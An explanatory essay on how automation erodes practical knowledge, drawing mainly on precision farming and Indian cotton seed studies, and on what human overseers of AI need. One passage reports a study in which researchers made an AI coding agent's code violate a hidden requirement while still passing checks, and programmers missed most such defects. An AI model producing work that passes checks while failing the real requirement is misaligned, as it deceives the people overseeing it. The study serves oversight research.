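# Loss of practical human knowledge under automation, from precision farming to the oversight of AI

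## What situated knowledge is and why supervising a machine calls for it

When people hand a task to an automated system, someone usually still has to check the result. That person often relies on knowledge gained by doing the task by hand, and automation removes many of the chances to gain it. Since the 1990s, for example, farmers have handed measuring, steering, spraying and milking to sensors, software and robots. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, programming and accounting are now in a similar position.

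A sensor on a potato harvester measures the crop as it comes in and records how much each part of the field yielded. Sometimes a lot of mud comes up with the potatoes, and the sensor counts it as crop, so the record shows a heavy yield where there was none. A stranger reading the record would see nothing odd, but a farmer who knows that ground and saw its condition that day would ask whether the figure makes sense. Oane Visser, an anthropologist who has studied digital farming in Europe and North America, described the problem to Smith in *Precision Agriculture and the Costs of Inaccuracy*. Visser was passing on what farmers had told him, and his account doesn't say how often they catch the error.

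### Situated knowledge, tacit knowledge and metis

Situated knowledge is knowledge of a particular place, herd, machine or case, gained by working with it and hard to separate from it. The phrase goes back to Donna Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988), an essay on feminism and science. Haraway criticized what she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She argued that every view, including the view through a satellite camera, comes from some position and leaves things out, and that only people who admit their position can answer for what they report. Agricultural researchers use the phrase more narrowly. *Considering farmers' situated knowledge of using agricultural decision support systems* (Lundström and Lindblom, 2018) uses it to mean the experience that farmers bring to software that advises them.

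The narrower sense matters more for checking a machine, but two of Haraway's points also apply. The first is that instruments have a position too, as the harvester's sensor does when it responds to whatever passes it. The second is her warning against romanticising the view from below, which takes skill to acquire and is as open to criticism as any other view.

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. Recognising a face is a standard example. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, he explained that a person relies on many clues while attending only to the whole they make up. Someone who sees at a glance that a field looks wrong may therefore be unable to list the clues. In a 1958 book, quoted in *A Toolkit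 for Travelling Facts*, Polanyi concluded that such skill passes from master to apprentice by example, and that an art nobody practises for a generation is lost altogether. He derived that conclusion from his theory of how skill is passed on, and it goes well beyond anything he had measured.

The political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word metis for much the same kind of knowledge. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), it means the practical skill and acquired intelligence with which people respond to constantly changing surroundings. People acquire it "only by long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks", a line quoted in *High Modernism made our world*. Scott contrasted metis with the abstract knowledge that states and their technical agencies use in planning. In *Beyond "the State" and Failed Schemes* (2005), the anthropologist Tania Li questioned the picture behind this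 contrast, in which an all-seeing state looks down on places beyond its reach.

The three ideas overlap but differ. A farmer's note that one corner of a field floods in April is situated knowledge, yet it is fully explicit. Metis also involves change, since last year's answer may not fit this year's field.

### Ploughing, spraying and hoeing

In *Farming is learned in the field, not in the classroom!*, Dimitrievski and Jönsson (2026) asked farmers in North Macedonia and Greece what skill consists of. They drew on two focus groups in Greece, four online interviews with organic farmers in North Macedonia, and one interview with a professor of precision agriculture in Thessaloniki. They call the results ethnographic episodes, but they analysed what people told them and did not observe the work.

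One young Macedonian farmer had a hilly field that always yielded better at the bottom. His brother had learned at school that water carries nutrients downhill, and suggested ploughing across the slope instead of up and down. The farmer tried it but did it badly, leaving the surface bumpy. His father was shocked and told him he didn't know what he was doing. Five years later, visiting Swiss experts found that the soil was still very poor, but they thought ploughing across the slope was right and said the benefit would take years to show. The family has ploughed that way ever since.

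The father judged the field at a glance because it did not match his idea of how it should look after ploughing. He was right about the workmanship, but he could not tell from the surface whether the new direction would help the soil. This sort of knowledge helps people notice departures from what is normal for a place, but it is much less useful for telling a fault from an improvement that nobody there has seen before. Someone who relies on it to supervise a machine will catch real failures and will also object to some outputs that are merely unfamiliar.

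The Greek farmers' spraying complicates the case for trusting local practice. The farmers accepted that they should use less pesticide, and some read humidity and temperature sensors in their fields on their phones. Yet they told the researchers that they sometimes sprayed because "the time has come", whether or not the plants needed it, so that neighbours could see them taking care. The professor's description of an unskilled student, who sprays when told to without asking questions, would fit this habit. Farmers' practical knowledge is mixed with custom and concern for reputation, so a decline in a traditional activity does not prove that useful knowledge has been lost.

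A farmer who hires people to hoe is already supervising someone else's work. She doesn't know the workers' skills when they arrive, so she judges them by how they hold the hoe, treat the soil, move around the plants and carry their bodies. Each worker takes one line of the crop, so she can see who left weeds behind or damaged plants. When a worker struggles, she takes the hoe and demonstrates. "I need to know how to do it properly," one farmer explained, so that she could teach it. She can check the work because she can do it herself. Someone supervising software sees the finished work but few signs, like a worker's posture and grip, that would have warned of problems early.

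### What precision agriculture is

Conventional farmers typically spread the same amount of fertiliser and pesticide over a whole field. Precision agriculture uses sensors, satellite positioning and software to measure variation and to advise on or control treatment. Legal Planet's *The Farm Is Not An Algorithm* describes the aim as giving each plant or animal exactly what it needs, and so saving water, energy and chemicals. Precision agriculture began on large farms in the American Midwest growing maize, soy and wheat, and those crops still get most of the attention.

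During a grain harvest, a yield monitor on the combine harvester logs grain flow, moisture, speed, the width of the cut and the GPS position every one or two seconds. According to Kansas State University's *Cleaning Yield Monitor Data Matters for Better Farm Decisions*, this usually produces a data point every 5 to 10 feet (1.5 to 3 metres) along the pass, with passes 15 to 40 feet apart. Software turns the points into a coloured map of high-yielding and low-yielding patches. The farmer, or another program, then uses the map to decide how much fertiliser each patch should get next season, and a variable-rate spreader changes the dose as it crosses the field. Other sensors are in the soil, on drones and satellites, or on milking robots.

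These tools differ in what they require of the farmer. Ingram and Maye (2020), in *What Are the Implications of Digitalisation for Agricultural Knowledge?*, separate equipment such as automatic steering, which farmers can use with the skills they already have, from systems that take in farm data and produce a prescription. Farmers have taken up the first kind widely and the second much more slowly. The tools also differ in whether the software advises the farmer or controls the machine. A farmer who receives advice can catch a wrong number before acting on it, but software that controls the machine may apply the treatment before anyone has looked at the number. One farmer told Visser that his new system sent out useful data and errors alike with lightning speed.

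Visser, Sippel and Thiemann (2021) observed in *Imprecision farming?* that hardly anyone had comprehensively examined the accuracy claimed for precision farming, although its benefits depend on it. Visser told Smith that a positioning system can be accurate to half a centimetre while the implement behind the tractor is twelve metres wide. He also recalled that Monsanto's software was mostly based on two years of data when it came out, although many experts wanted at least five. A farmer may have thirty or forty years of experience on the same land. So somebody still has to calibrate the sensors and check whether the results are plausible, for example when a yield figure jumps because the driver sped up.

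### What an overseer needs

An overseer is a person responsible for noticing when an automated system is wrong and acting on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for AI, requiring deliberate oversight by people whom an organisation has assigned and trained to monitor a system and intervene. The farmer in the cab, who oversees the machine only by default, does not meet that standard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that AI overseers are typically either domain experts who can judge whether an output is accurate or specialists trained to detect AI failures. Of these two groups, the domain experts are the ones whose knowledge comes from doing the work.

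The hard part of supervising a machine is catching subtle failures, such as mud in the potato record, which set off no alarm and look like normal output to someone who does not know the case. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a series of Python tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks, they deliberately made the agent's code violate a less obvious requirement while still passing the checks that the programmers could run. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

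Success rose with self-rated skill in Python, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This pattern would be expected if checking depends more on knowledge of the work than on familiarity with the tool. But the groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and fluency in Python is a general skill, not the situated knowledge that comes from working with a particular program's code over time.

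Catching a subtle failure and doing something about it takes three separate things.

- **Noticing.** The overseer has to see that something is off. In the harvester, this means being surprised by a heavy yield on poor ground.
- **Explaining.** The overseer has to work out what the oddity means. A high reading could come from mud, a badly calibrated sensor or a good patch of soil, and each calls for a different response. Some of the programmers in the experiment had evidence of the defect in front of them and misread it.
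- **Standing.** The overseer needs the authority and the practical means to act, and has to be able to afford the consequences.

The last of these can fail even when the knowledge is intact. One Macedonian farmer could see that a girl in her hoeing group was bad at the work, but tolerated her because the girl's mother was a good worker with influence over the others. Owners of milking robots can face a worse version of this problem. Visser said that if the cows stop entering the machine, the contract makes the farmer prove that the weather, the animals, the buildings and the style of farming could not be the cause. A farmer may be right that the robot is at fault and still be unable to prove it. For AI, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a system should not harm the careers of people whom managers judge on throughput.

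*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight, and the split corresponds roughly to two of them. Noticing and explaining belong to what the paper calls epistemic access, and standing belongs to causal power. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the overseer's conduct and aims. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, also addresses what overseers should know. It calls for them to remain aware that they may rely too readily on the output, but a person can be aware of that tendency without knowing what a particular field normally yields.

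### The question, and what would count as evidence

Delegating work to a machine may weaken people's ability to notice its subtle failures, and Ingram and Maye explain why. Handing over routine monitoring spares farmers tedious work and frees them for larger decisions, but it also removes chances to observe and so to gain experience. Ingram and Maye also give reasons on the other side. Sensors may teach farmers more about their land than they knew before, and may make up for knowledge lost with an older generation. People also learn new things in order to use a new tool well, which the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone calls skilling. Ingram and Maye's article is a perspective paper and contains no measurements that would decide between these possibilities.

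Direct evidence of lost knowledge would be a measured fall, traceable to delegation, in unaided detection, which is people's ability to find a specified kind of error without the automated system's help. A farm may catch more sick cows with sensors than it did without them, while its farmer, working alone, would catch fewer than before. Both changes matter, but only the second is about the farmer's knowledge.

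Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer can err by missing a fault or by raising a false alarm. Measuring detection therefore requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose one inspector flags 80% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones, while another flags 90% and 35%. The second catches more faults because they flag cases more readily, not because they are better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. The usual index of discrimination, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and it is 1.68 for the first inspector and 1.67 for the second. Likewise, a fall in the number of faults caught could mean that people have lost the knowledge they need to see them, or only that they have become more reluctant to report them.

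Showing that delegation caused a decline in knowledge is harder still. Ideally, researchers would test the same people before and after they hand over the work, alongside similar people who kept doing it. Without those comparisons, an apparent decline might arise because farmers who buy robots differed from their neighbours all along, or because experienced staff left in the same years. The programming experiment has no such comparison over time, and its participants could question the agent while they checked its code. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed twelve regular users of AI, one of whom said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Much of the evidence from farms also consists of people's own reports of what they no longer do or know. Such reports can show that a farmer walks the field less often, but researchers would need a test to find out whether that farmer would miss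 a sick patch of crop on the next walk.

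## How farmers build skill with a technology, and what stops them

Some people who supervise a technology never had a fair chance to learn how it behaves, and a test that looked only for a decline in their knowledge would miss them. Stone (2007), in *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*, offered a theory of how this happens to farmers. He defined skilling as developing the ability to perform with a technology under variable conditions. A farmer has to combine knowledge of crops with guesses about weather and pests, and with whatever help and supplies other people provide that year. She can read the description on a seed packet, but she still has to find out how the seed grows on her own land in dry and wet years.

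### Learning by testing and learning by copying

Stone borrowed the distinction between environmental and social learning from research on cultural evolution. Environmental learning is learning from the results one observes in one's own practice, as when a farmer plants two kinds of seed side by side and compares the harvests. Social learning is learning from teachers or by copying others, and it has known biases. People may copy someone of high standing regardless of how well that person does with the practice (prestige bias), or copy what most others do (conformist bias).

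On a farm the two kinds of learning overlap. A farmer judges her own yield partly by what her neighbour got from the same seed. If she plants what her neighbours plant, she is assuming that one of them had evidence for it. Copying spares each farmer from testing everything herself, as long as someone is testing. The theorists Stone drew on expect people to copy more when testing is expensive and its results are unreliable. But that is also when there is the least tested knowledge to copy, so a practice can spread through a village with almost no evidence behind it.

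Stone identified three conditions that make testing expensive and unreliable:

- **Inconsistent effects.** An insecticide may work well one year and badly the next, because pests become resistant and because the spray also kills the insects that eat them. Farmers can't easily observe either change.
- **Unrecognisable products.** A farmer who doesn't know what is in the bag can't connect the harvest with the seed.
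- **Change faster than learning.** Cotton gives one harvest a year, so a seed may leave the market before a farmer has seen it through a bad season.

He called the resulting failure to learn agricultural deskilling and distinguished it from the factory deskilling that Harry Braverman had described in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). In Braverman's account, capitalism keeps separating mental from manual work, and employers replace skilled workers, who cost more and are harder to control, with machines and less skilled workers.

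According to Stone, farming differs from factory work in three ways. Prices, pests, crops and government policies keep changing, so farmers who are deskilled lose an ongoing process of learning more than a fixed set of skills. Farmers also learn much more from one another than factory workers do, by watching, discussing and joining in each other's work, and they have to plan the whole of production themselves. Farmers can therefore lose skill when something upsets the balance between testing things themselves and copying others, even if no machine has taken over a task.

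Most importantly, farmers still need the skill. A fast-food worker doesn't need to know how to cook because the restaurant has automated the frying, but a farmer who can't tell one seed from another must still choose one. Stone compared such a farmer to a chef who has to keep inventing dishes while someone changes the labels on the ingredients and the stove's temperature keeps shifting. Anyone who must judge a machine's work without having learned how the machine behaves is more like that chef than the fast-food worker.

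### Hybrid corn and pesticides in the United States

Stone built on two American cases. In 1993 the historian Deborah Fitzgerald argued that hybrid corn had deskilled farmers. Before hybrids, farmers chose seed by features such as the colour and indentation of the kernels, which they had learned to associate with their own growing conditions. Some tracked the results of their choices on score-cards for years. According to a summary of Fitzgerald's argument in Farm Progress (2009), farmers could no longer predict how a seed would perform on their farms once they used hybrids. In its 1936 catalogue, the seed company Funk Brothers told farmers that they might not know which strain to order and offered to choose one for them.

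The biology of hybrids reinforced this dependence. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines. The resulting plants are vigorous, but their seed does not reliably perform as well. Curry (2023) explained in *Breeding confusion* that farmers therefore had to buy new seed every year, and breeders and companies took over the selection of corn.

The judgement that farmers gave up had not always been good. From 1919 Martin Mosher, a farm adviser in Woodford County, Illinois, tested the yield of corn from 118 local farmers. Each brought 100 ears, and he grew samples in four plots for three years. Curry (2023), in *The Cornbelt's Last Open Pollinated Corn*, recounted that the winner was a variety kept by a farmer named George Krug. It beat the overall average by 6.6 bushels an acre, though its ears looked uneven and unimpressive. Corn shows had been giving prizes for handsome, uniform ears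 since the 1890s. Krug had picked plump kernels from healthy plants for 14 years, so careful selection did help, but farmers needed an organised test to discover that the best-looking corn was not the most productive.

American farmers also got a great deal in return. Corn yields more than doubled during the decades when hybrids took over, and researchers attribute about half of the increase to breeding. In a comment on Stone's paper, Stephen Brush asked whether Corn Belt farmers who buy seed know less than their grandfathers, who never had to deal with futures markets or finance a large operation. Stone agreed that these farmers, Fitzgerald's best-known case, were a poor example of deskilling. They did not meet his definition because they had lost a skill they no longer needed and could still choose sensibly among seeds that were mostly recognisable, consistent and slow to change.

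However, American farmers could not always recognise the seed they were buying. In 1970 a fungal blight in the country's corn caused losses of more than a billion dollars. About 85% of the hybrid corn shared genetic material that made it susceptible. The activist Pat Mooney later argued that the many brand names had hidden this uniformity from farmers, who thought they were buying different seeds.

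In *Management in a Bottle*, the economist Ann Vandeman (1995) described a cycle in which, as Stone summarises the argument, farmers who know less about insect ecology use more insecticide. Heavy spraying then breeds resistance and pollutes the land. It also makes insect numbers fluctuate more, so farmers have more to learn about the pests just as they are relying on insecticide instead.

### Cotton seed in Warangal

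Stone developed the theory from fieldwork in Warangal, a district of southern India where cotton is a major crop. In 2002, India approved its first genetically modified crop, Bt cotton. It carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant produce an insecticide against bollworms, the caterpillars that feed on it. Monsanto, which had developed the gene construct, cited rising sales as proof that farmers had tried the seed on small areas and found that it worked.

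The Warangal study is about seeds, and the farmers in it had not handed any measuring or monitoring over to machines. It can show how learning fails when products are confusing and short-lived, but it can't show what happens to farmers' own skill at observation when they rely on sensors.

Stone and his colleagues surveyed between 147 and 591 cotton-growing households for each crop year from 2002 to 2005. They sampled small, medium and large landowners at random, in four villages at first and nine by the end. Stone also spent about 45 weeks in the field and surveyed 37 shops in Warangal City. Between 2003 and 2005 those shops sold 125 brands of cotton seed from 61 companies. Of the 78 brands they sold in 2005, only 24 had been sold in 2003.

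Many brand names were also misleading. Some packets held different seed from what was on the label, and some companies sold the same seed under several names. A local expert told Stone that Bunny, a favourite in several towns, was identical to four other seeds on the market. The district's main city had one government inspector, who visited fewer than half of its seed sellers and did not test whether the seed matched the box.

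Bt hybrids rose from 1% of the shops' cotton seed sales in 2003 to 20% in 2004 and 62% in 2005, though only 14 of the shops could supply figures for 2003. In the village of Gudeppad, a single brand made up 83% of farmers' seed choices in 2005. On their own, these figures would fit Monsanto's explanation, since a seed that did well in trials might also spread fast.

Stone rejected that explanation because villages had been rushing from one conventional seed to another before Bt cotton took off. In Gudeppad, Brahma and Ganesh were the favourites in 2003, Chitra took over in 2004, and by 2005 all three had almost disappeared. Ganesh had given Gudeppad's highest average yield in the year before farmers dropped it. Chitra hardly sold in Oorugonda, 3 kilometres away, even though it had the same soils, local climate and access to shops. Neither farmers nor seed sellers could give Stone an agronomic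 reason for these swings.

Farmers also did not try new seeds cautiously. In 2003, about 59% of their seed choices were brands they had never planted before. Among households planting a brand for the first time, 70% planted new seed on all of their cotton land, and fewer than 15% planted it on half or less. By contrast, farmers in a classic study of Iowa in the 1940s first tried hybrid corn on a median of 30% of their corn land. Even in America, though, fast adoption was weak evidence that a seed was profitable. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, found that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in 1936, and argued that a government campaign better explained its early spread.

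Many Warangal farmers also knew little about what they had planted. When the 2004 survey asked about each farmer's main cotton seed, 45% said they did not know how much water it needed and 38% did not know whether it resisted any insects. Boll size was the one trait farmers regularly discussed. Yet of the 280 growers of the most popular Bt seed who said they knew its boll size, only 44% correctly said it was medium.

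The Chitra craze began when a seed marketer gave a free box of seed to a respected farmer in Gudeppad and later brought others to see the crop. He harvested about 15 quintals (1,500 kilograms) an acre from Chitra and about 14 from each of three other brands, a difference visitors could not have seen in the field. Of 25 growers who gave a main reason for choosing Chitra the next year, 16 cited him. None of those Stone interviewed could say what they had seen there beyond a "good yield". "Everyone is copying everyone else, which results in fads, not testing," Stone said in WashU's *Genetically modified crops add new layer to Indian farming*.

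Stone did not blame genetic modification for this, because the fads began before Bt cotton arrived. In the state of Gujarat, farmers got hold of the parent lines of an illegal Bt seed and bred their own crosses. They could also buy seed loose, which made small trials easier. In Warangal, farmers relied more on results when choosing rice seed than when choosing cotton seed. Farmers in Saireddipally, the best-educated village in the study, changed cotton seeds more gradually than those in the other villages. They also kept first plantings small more often, though this finding is based on only 14 households.

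### Did the farmers have good reasons to copy?

*Current Anthropology* printed ten comments with the paper, and several offered other explanations for the fads. Pierre-Benoit Joly suggested that the seeds might differ so little that farmers had no reason to care which one they planted. Stone answered that the differences mattered, because some seeds stopped producing after five months while others lasted eight, and a disease in 2004 had ravaged some brands and spared others. But his own evidence gives Joly some support. When five brands contain the same seed, a farmer loses nothing by choosing among them on a neighbour's word, though she can't be sure of that unless she knows they are the same.

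David Cleveland proposed that poorer farmers were sensibly copying richer ones, who could afford to experiment. The survey data are evidence against this. Farmers with more land did try new seeds more often, but they tended to plant most or all of their cotton land with them, as other farmers did. Neighbours who copied them were planting seeds that the richer farmers were still trying and had not yet found to be good.

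Robert Tripp, who had advised on the 2003 survey, pointed out that these farmers had little land to spare for trials and that a packet of Bt seed cost $38. The median cotton-growing household had 2 acres of cotton in 2003. The price is a weaker objection than the shortage of land, because the data on first plantings come from 2003, when nearly everyone bought conventional seed at about a quarter of that price, and farmers could split a packet. Tripp thought that farmers' organisations or universities should run the trials and pass on simple rules, such as which varieties do badly on sandy soil. Farmers could then choose well without each having to experiment.

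Lawrence Busch compared the seed market to a used-car lot, where the dealer knows the car's faults and the buyer does not. Stone thought Warangal's farmers were in one respect worse off than car buyers, who distrust the dealer and ask for a test drive. The farmers trusted the seed sellers, who often knew little about the new brands.

Ronald Herring raised the hardest problem for the theory, which is that Stone had not shown that Warangal's farmers were ever skilled at choosing cotton seed. Their grandfathers might have planted the same low-yielding crop every year out of habit, in which case losing the old ways could be an improvement. Stone conceded that he had no data on how earlier generations learned. He replied that older cotton had yielded less but more predictably, and that farmers then had a better idea of what they were planting. The surveys show that farmers were learning little,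 which is enough for deskilling in Stone's sense of disrupted learning. But they began after the hybrid market had become chaotic, so they are not evidence that farmers had once known more.

### Higher yields without better judgement

Whatever the reasons for it, the rush to Bt cotton turned out well for most of the farmers over the next few years. *Field versus Farm in Warangal* (Stone 2010) compares four of the villages in 2003, when almost nobody there grew Bt cotton, with 2007, when almost everybody did. Average yields rose by 18%, and insecticide sprayings fell by 55%.

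| Village | Access to information (score) | Yield in 2003 (quintals per hectare) | Yield in 2007 (quintals per hectare) | Change in yield | Sprayings in 2003 | Sprayings in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru | 1.8 | 11.4 | 18.3 | +60% | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Kalleda | 2.7 | 11.1 | 17.2 | +55% | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Gudeppad | 3.4 | 22.8 | 30.4 | +34% | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| Saireddipally | 4.2 | 24.8 | 22.4 | −10% (not significant) | 10.7 | 5.5 |

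The overall 18% rise in yield probably understates the rise in a typical village. High-yielding Gudeppad supplied 61% of the 2003 sample but only a third of the 2007 one, which pulls the later average down. When the four villages are weighted equally, yields rose by about 26% and spraying fell by about half.

Many earlier studies compared the first farmers to buy Bt cotton with everyone else, but the first buyers tended to be richer and more capable. Stone avoided this flaw by comparing whole villages over time, though he had no villages that kept growing conventional cotton for comparison. Yields across the state had begun to recover four years before Bt cotton arrived, and rainfall in Warangal was somewhat higher in 2007. The gene probably caused much of the drop in spraying, since it targets the bollworms that farmers had been spraying against, but how much it raised yields is less certain.

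A technology can help people who cannot evaluate it. The new plants made their own insecticide, regardless of what the farmer knew about it. The gains were largest in Ravuru and Kalleda, where farmers had the least access to information, while Saireddipally, where they had the most, had no measurable gain in yield. Stone attributes this to farmers in the better-off villages having already controlled bollworms better, which left less damage for the new seed to prevent.

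Farmers did not get better at choosing seed during this period. The leading Bt cotton brand of 2005 soon lost popularity, and neither farmers nor sellers could explain why. In 2008, 88% of households that bought cotton seed bought at least one box of another brand, Mallika, mostly because others were buying it. By then companies were selling 281 Bt hybrids based on four versions of the technology. None of the farmers or sellers Stone interviewed that year knew there were four versions or how they differed.

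The pests had also changed. In 2003 farmers had talked to Stone mostly about caterpillars, but in 2007 they said 58% of their sprayings were for aphids or for leaf damage that aphids probably caused. Bt genes have no established effect on aphids. Stone feared that each new product would relieve the latest problem while making it harder for farmers to learn how to manage the next one.

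## What precision tools changed in crop farmers' knowledge

Cotton growers in Warangal struggled to learn about their seed even though they made all their observations themselves. Farmers who use yield monitors, satellite images and variable-rate spreaders leave some of that observation to machines. Stone (2022), in *Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy*, cited estimates that farmers use digital tools on more than 75% of American corn acres and 80% of Australian grain farms.

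Researchers who have interviewed crop farmers who use precision tools, and the people who advise and sell to them, describe four changes. Farmers look at some things less, learn things they could not have known before, depend more on knowledge held by firms and advisers, and judge one another by a partly new standard. Nearly all the evidence is what people say has changed. None of these researchers tested how well farmers could judge a crop unaided before and after they adopted the tools.

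### Less time looking at the crop

Some of the best evidence that farmers observe less comes from *Smart farming technologies and changes to farm work* (Nettle and Ingram, 2025). Farmers in the study, especially those working alone or on small farms, welcomed the time they saved, including by having to observe fields and animals less often. The researchers interviewed ten farmers in the UK and seven in Australia between April and August 2023. Nine had arable farms, some with livestock, five had dairy farms and three were in horticulture. The researchers then presented their findings to an online forum where farmers, advisers and industry representatives could correct them.

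The manager of a large Australian dairy farm used satellite software to decide where the cows should graze next, and said there was no time to spend two hours walking the paddocks. The manager still looked at the grass, but could go straight to the paddocks the software picked. This is efficient as long as the software picks the right ones, but the manager sees less of the others, where any problem the software missed would be.

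There is less evidence on whether farmers check the machine's plan before it acts. Gardezi and Stock (2021), in *Growing algorithmic governmentality*, quoted an extension worker in South Dakota, whose job is to bring university research to farmers. This person guessed that 5% of the farmers they had worked with reviewed their maps before anyone spread the fertiliser. Another extension worker complained that farmers followed fertiliser recommendations without understanding them, even when the business that made the recommendation also sold the fertiliser.

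If the 5% figure is roughly right, most of those farmers could not have caught a bad prescription in time. But the figure is one adviser's guess about their own clients, and it doesn't show that farmers used to check more, since a farmer who spread the same dose everywhere had no map to review.

Gardezi and Stock explain the lack of checking by distinguishing strategic trust, which rests on experience of how well something has worked, from moralistic trust, which rests on shared values. A farmer might trust the software on moralistic grounds because that is what a modern, responsible farmer does. They argue that technology firms cultivate moralistic trust by presenting their data as superior to farmers' experience. The result would look much like the precision trap that Visser and colleagues describe, in which exaggerated belief in digital data leads people to drop their other checks.

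The quotations don't show which kind of trust these farmers have. A farmer whose co-operative has given good advice for ten years might skip the map for purely strategic reasons. One South Dakota farmer in the same research seemed to be weighing the evidence, listing ways a yield map or a soil sample could be wrong but still considering both valuable if people did them correctly.

### What maps and images added

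Most of the farmers Nettle and Ingram interviewed said the tools had added to what they knew. A British organic grower said the tools had built on the farm's knowledge without eroding it. An Australian arable farmer said his father had asked him which areas slugs had damaged. On his phone, he marked the likely areas on a satellite image showing plant health, estimated from the light plants reflect, and sent it to his father. He might also fly a drone to show everyone how far the problem extended.

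The image helped this family notice where the crop was thin more quickly than they would have by walking the field. It could not show that slugs were the cause, since a waterlogged patch or a blocked seed drill can also leave a crop thin. That explanation had to come from the farmers, who already knew about the slugs.

Employees learned too. One Australian farmer took on a man who had just a truck licence and taught him to make field maps and handle the data files. The same farmer said that people who understood both spatial statistics and agronomy were so scarce that "we have to create them". Several other farmers described checking the data against conditions on the ground, known as ground-truthing. A British sheep farmer treated the data as a backup and would not have based a decision on it alone.

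Van der Velden, Klerkx and colleagues (2024), in *Cyborg farmers*, give the fullest account of how the two kinds of knowledge combine. They conducted 25 in-depth interviews with male Dutch crop farmers, contractors, researchers and technology developers. Their "cyborg farmer" uses precision tools but stays in close physical touch with the land, and interprets the data through what he sees and feels there. They call the pull between data and intuition a productive tension. For instance, a map might show poor yield in a strip where the driver remembers the wheels slipping in wet soil, so he may suspect a cause that the map does not record.

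A farmer like this would make a good overseer, because they would treat any disagreement between the map and the field as a reason to look again. The interviews show that some people work this way, or believe they do, but not how common it is among farmers, partly because some of the 25 people interviewed were not farmers.

The new knowledge also takes a lot of work to get. One British arable farmer had gone from spending none of his working time on technology to spending 15%. The organic grower who was so positive about the tools had tried for three years to get grain-quality data out of a piece of equipment. Nobody could extract the data in the first year, the company lost it in the second, and the grower was still waiting for the third year's. An Australian farmer found it quick to call up information but slow to turn it into a profitable decision. Some arable farmers spent so long fixing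 software that they had no time to analyse anything.

Nettle and Ingram's sample probably overrepresents people who are comfortable with the tools. Many of the farmers said an interest in computers had drawn them to precision farming, and the researchers recruited through their own contacts, referrals and newsletters. The researchers also say that they were studying general effects on work and did not compare farms before and after adoption.

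### Knowledge held by firms and advisers

When farmers no longer work something out themselves, someone else may do it for them. Comi, a sociologist who interviewed agronomists and seed sellers in the American Midwest, argues that a precision farmer is usually no longer one person. He proposes the term "distributed farmer" for the people and equipment that jointly make the decisions. The owner might know that the low corner floods, the agronomist might know how the fertiliser formula works, and a software company might hold the records. Each of them could miss a mistake that would be obvious to someone with all three pieces of information.

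Comi's informants described a system in which they play a large part, and farmers might have described that part as smaller. How far the knowledge moves also depends on the farm. Nettle and Ingram found that larger and corporate farms bought the skills they needed from advisers, while small and medium-sized ones mostly taught themselves or relied on a son or daughter who was good with computers.

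The equipment can also make farmers depend on its manufacturer. Sociology Lens' *Smart Farming* reports on five years of interviews with farmers and technology firms in several countries, and identifies dependency as the main drawback of smart machinery. Gardezi and Stock give the example of new John Deere tractors, whose digital locks stop owners from making repairs themselves, so they have to use an authorised dealer. Farmers who repair their own equipment learn how it fails, which helps them judge whether a strange reading comes from the crop or the sensor.

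Ogunyiola, Stock and Gardezi (2024) go further and argue that technology firms design precision tools to dispossess farmers of their autonomy and their control over production. They take the idea from Marxist accounts of peasants driven off their land. The comparison is clearly weak for knowledge, because a farmer still knows just as much after a company copies the farm's yield data, whereas a peasant loses the field that a landlord encloses. Farmers lose knowledge only if they stop observing, or if they depend on records that the company won't release or that nobody on the farm can read. An academic in Vermont feared that farmers would not know what to do with their data even if firms handed it over.

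Stone points out that many industrialised farmers have for decades paid outsiders to make decisions, so he thinks digital tools probably pose no new threat to their autonomy.

### Who counts as a good farmer

Farmers learn partly by copying people they respect, so a change in whom they respect could alter what the next generation chooses to learn. Ogunyiola and Gardezi (2022), in *Restoring sense out of disorder?*, examined this with six focus groups and a follow-up survey in late 2019. They chose South Dakota, where farms average 1,459 acres and mostly grow commodity crops such as corn and soybeans, and Vermont, where farms average 176 acres and dairy, fruit and vegetables are common. Of the 52 participants, 22 worked in universities or extension, 15 worked for non-profit organisations, nine developed technology and only six were mainly farmers. More than half of the university, extension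 and non-profit participants farmed on the side.

Ogunyiola and Gardezi conclude that people are coming to see a good farmer as someone who gathers data and uses local knowledge to validate the software's models. A South Dakota farmer wanted more sensors, but also wanted people out on the land to check them. All the participants agreed that a good farmer should still scout a field before spraying it. A developer in Vermont thought the main obstacle was that farmers don't see themselves as data scientists, though they weren't mechanics before there were tractors either.

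A validator in this sense is an overseer, and the focus groups suggest that many farmers were not ready for that role. Participants said that few farmers or agronomists understood how the software reached its recommendations, and one called it a black box. People may well admire farmers who check the model, but very few farmers do so. The estimate that 5% of farmers review their fertiliser maps appears to come from the same discussions.

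One South Dakota farmer told the group about following gut feeling over the data. The farmer planted 18,000 seeds where 11,000 to 13,000 was usual, and added 100 units more fertiliser than the soil samples indicated. The corn yielded 190, presumably in bushels an acre, while the neighbours were delighted with 120 to 130. The story shows that some farmers still act on their own judgement. But it is poor evidence that gut feeling was more reliable than the soil test, because it covers only one good season and omits both the cost of the extra seed and fertiliser and how much of the fertiliser ended up in the water.

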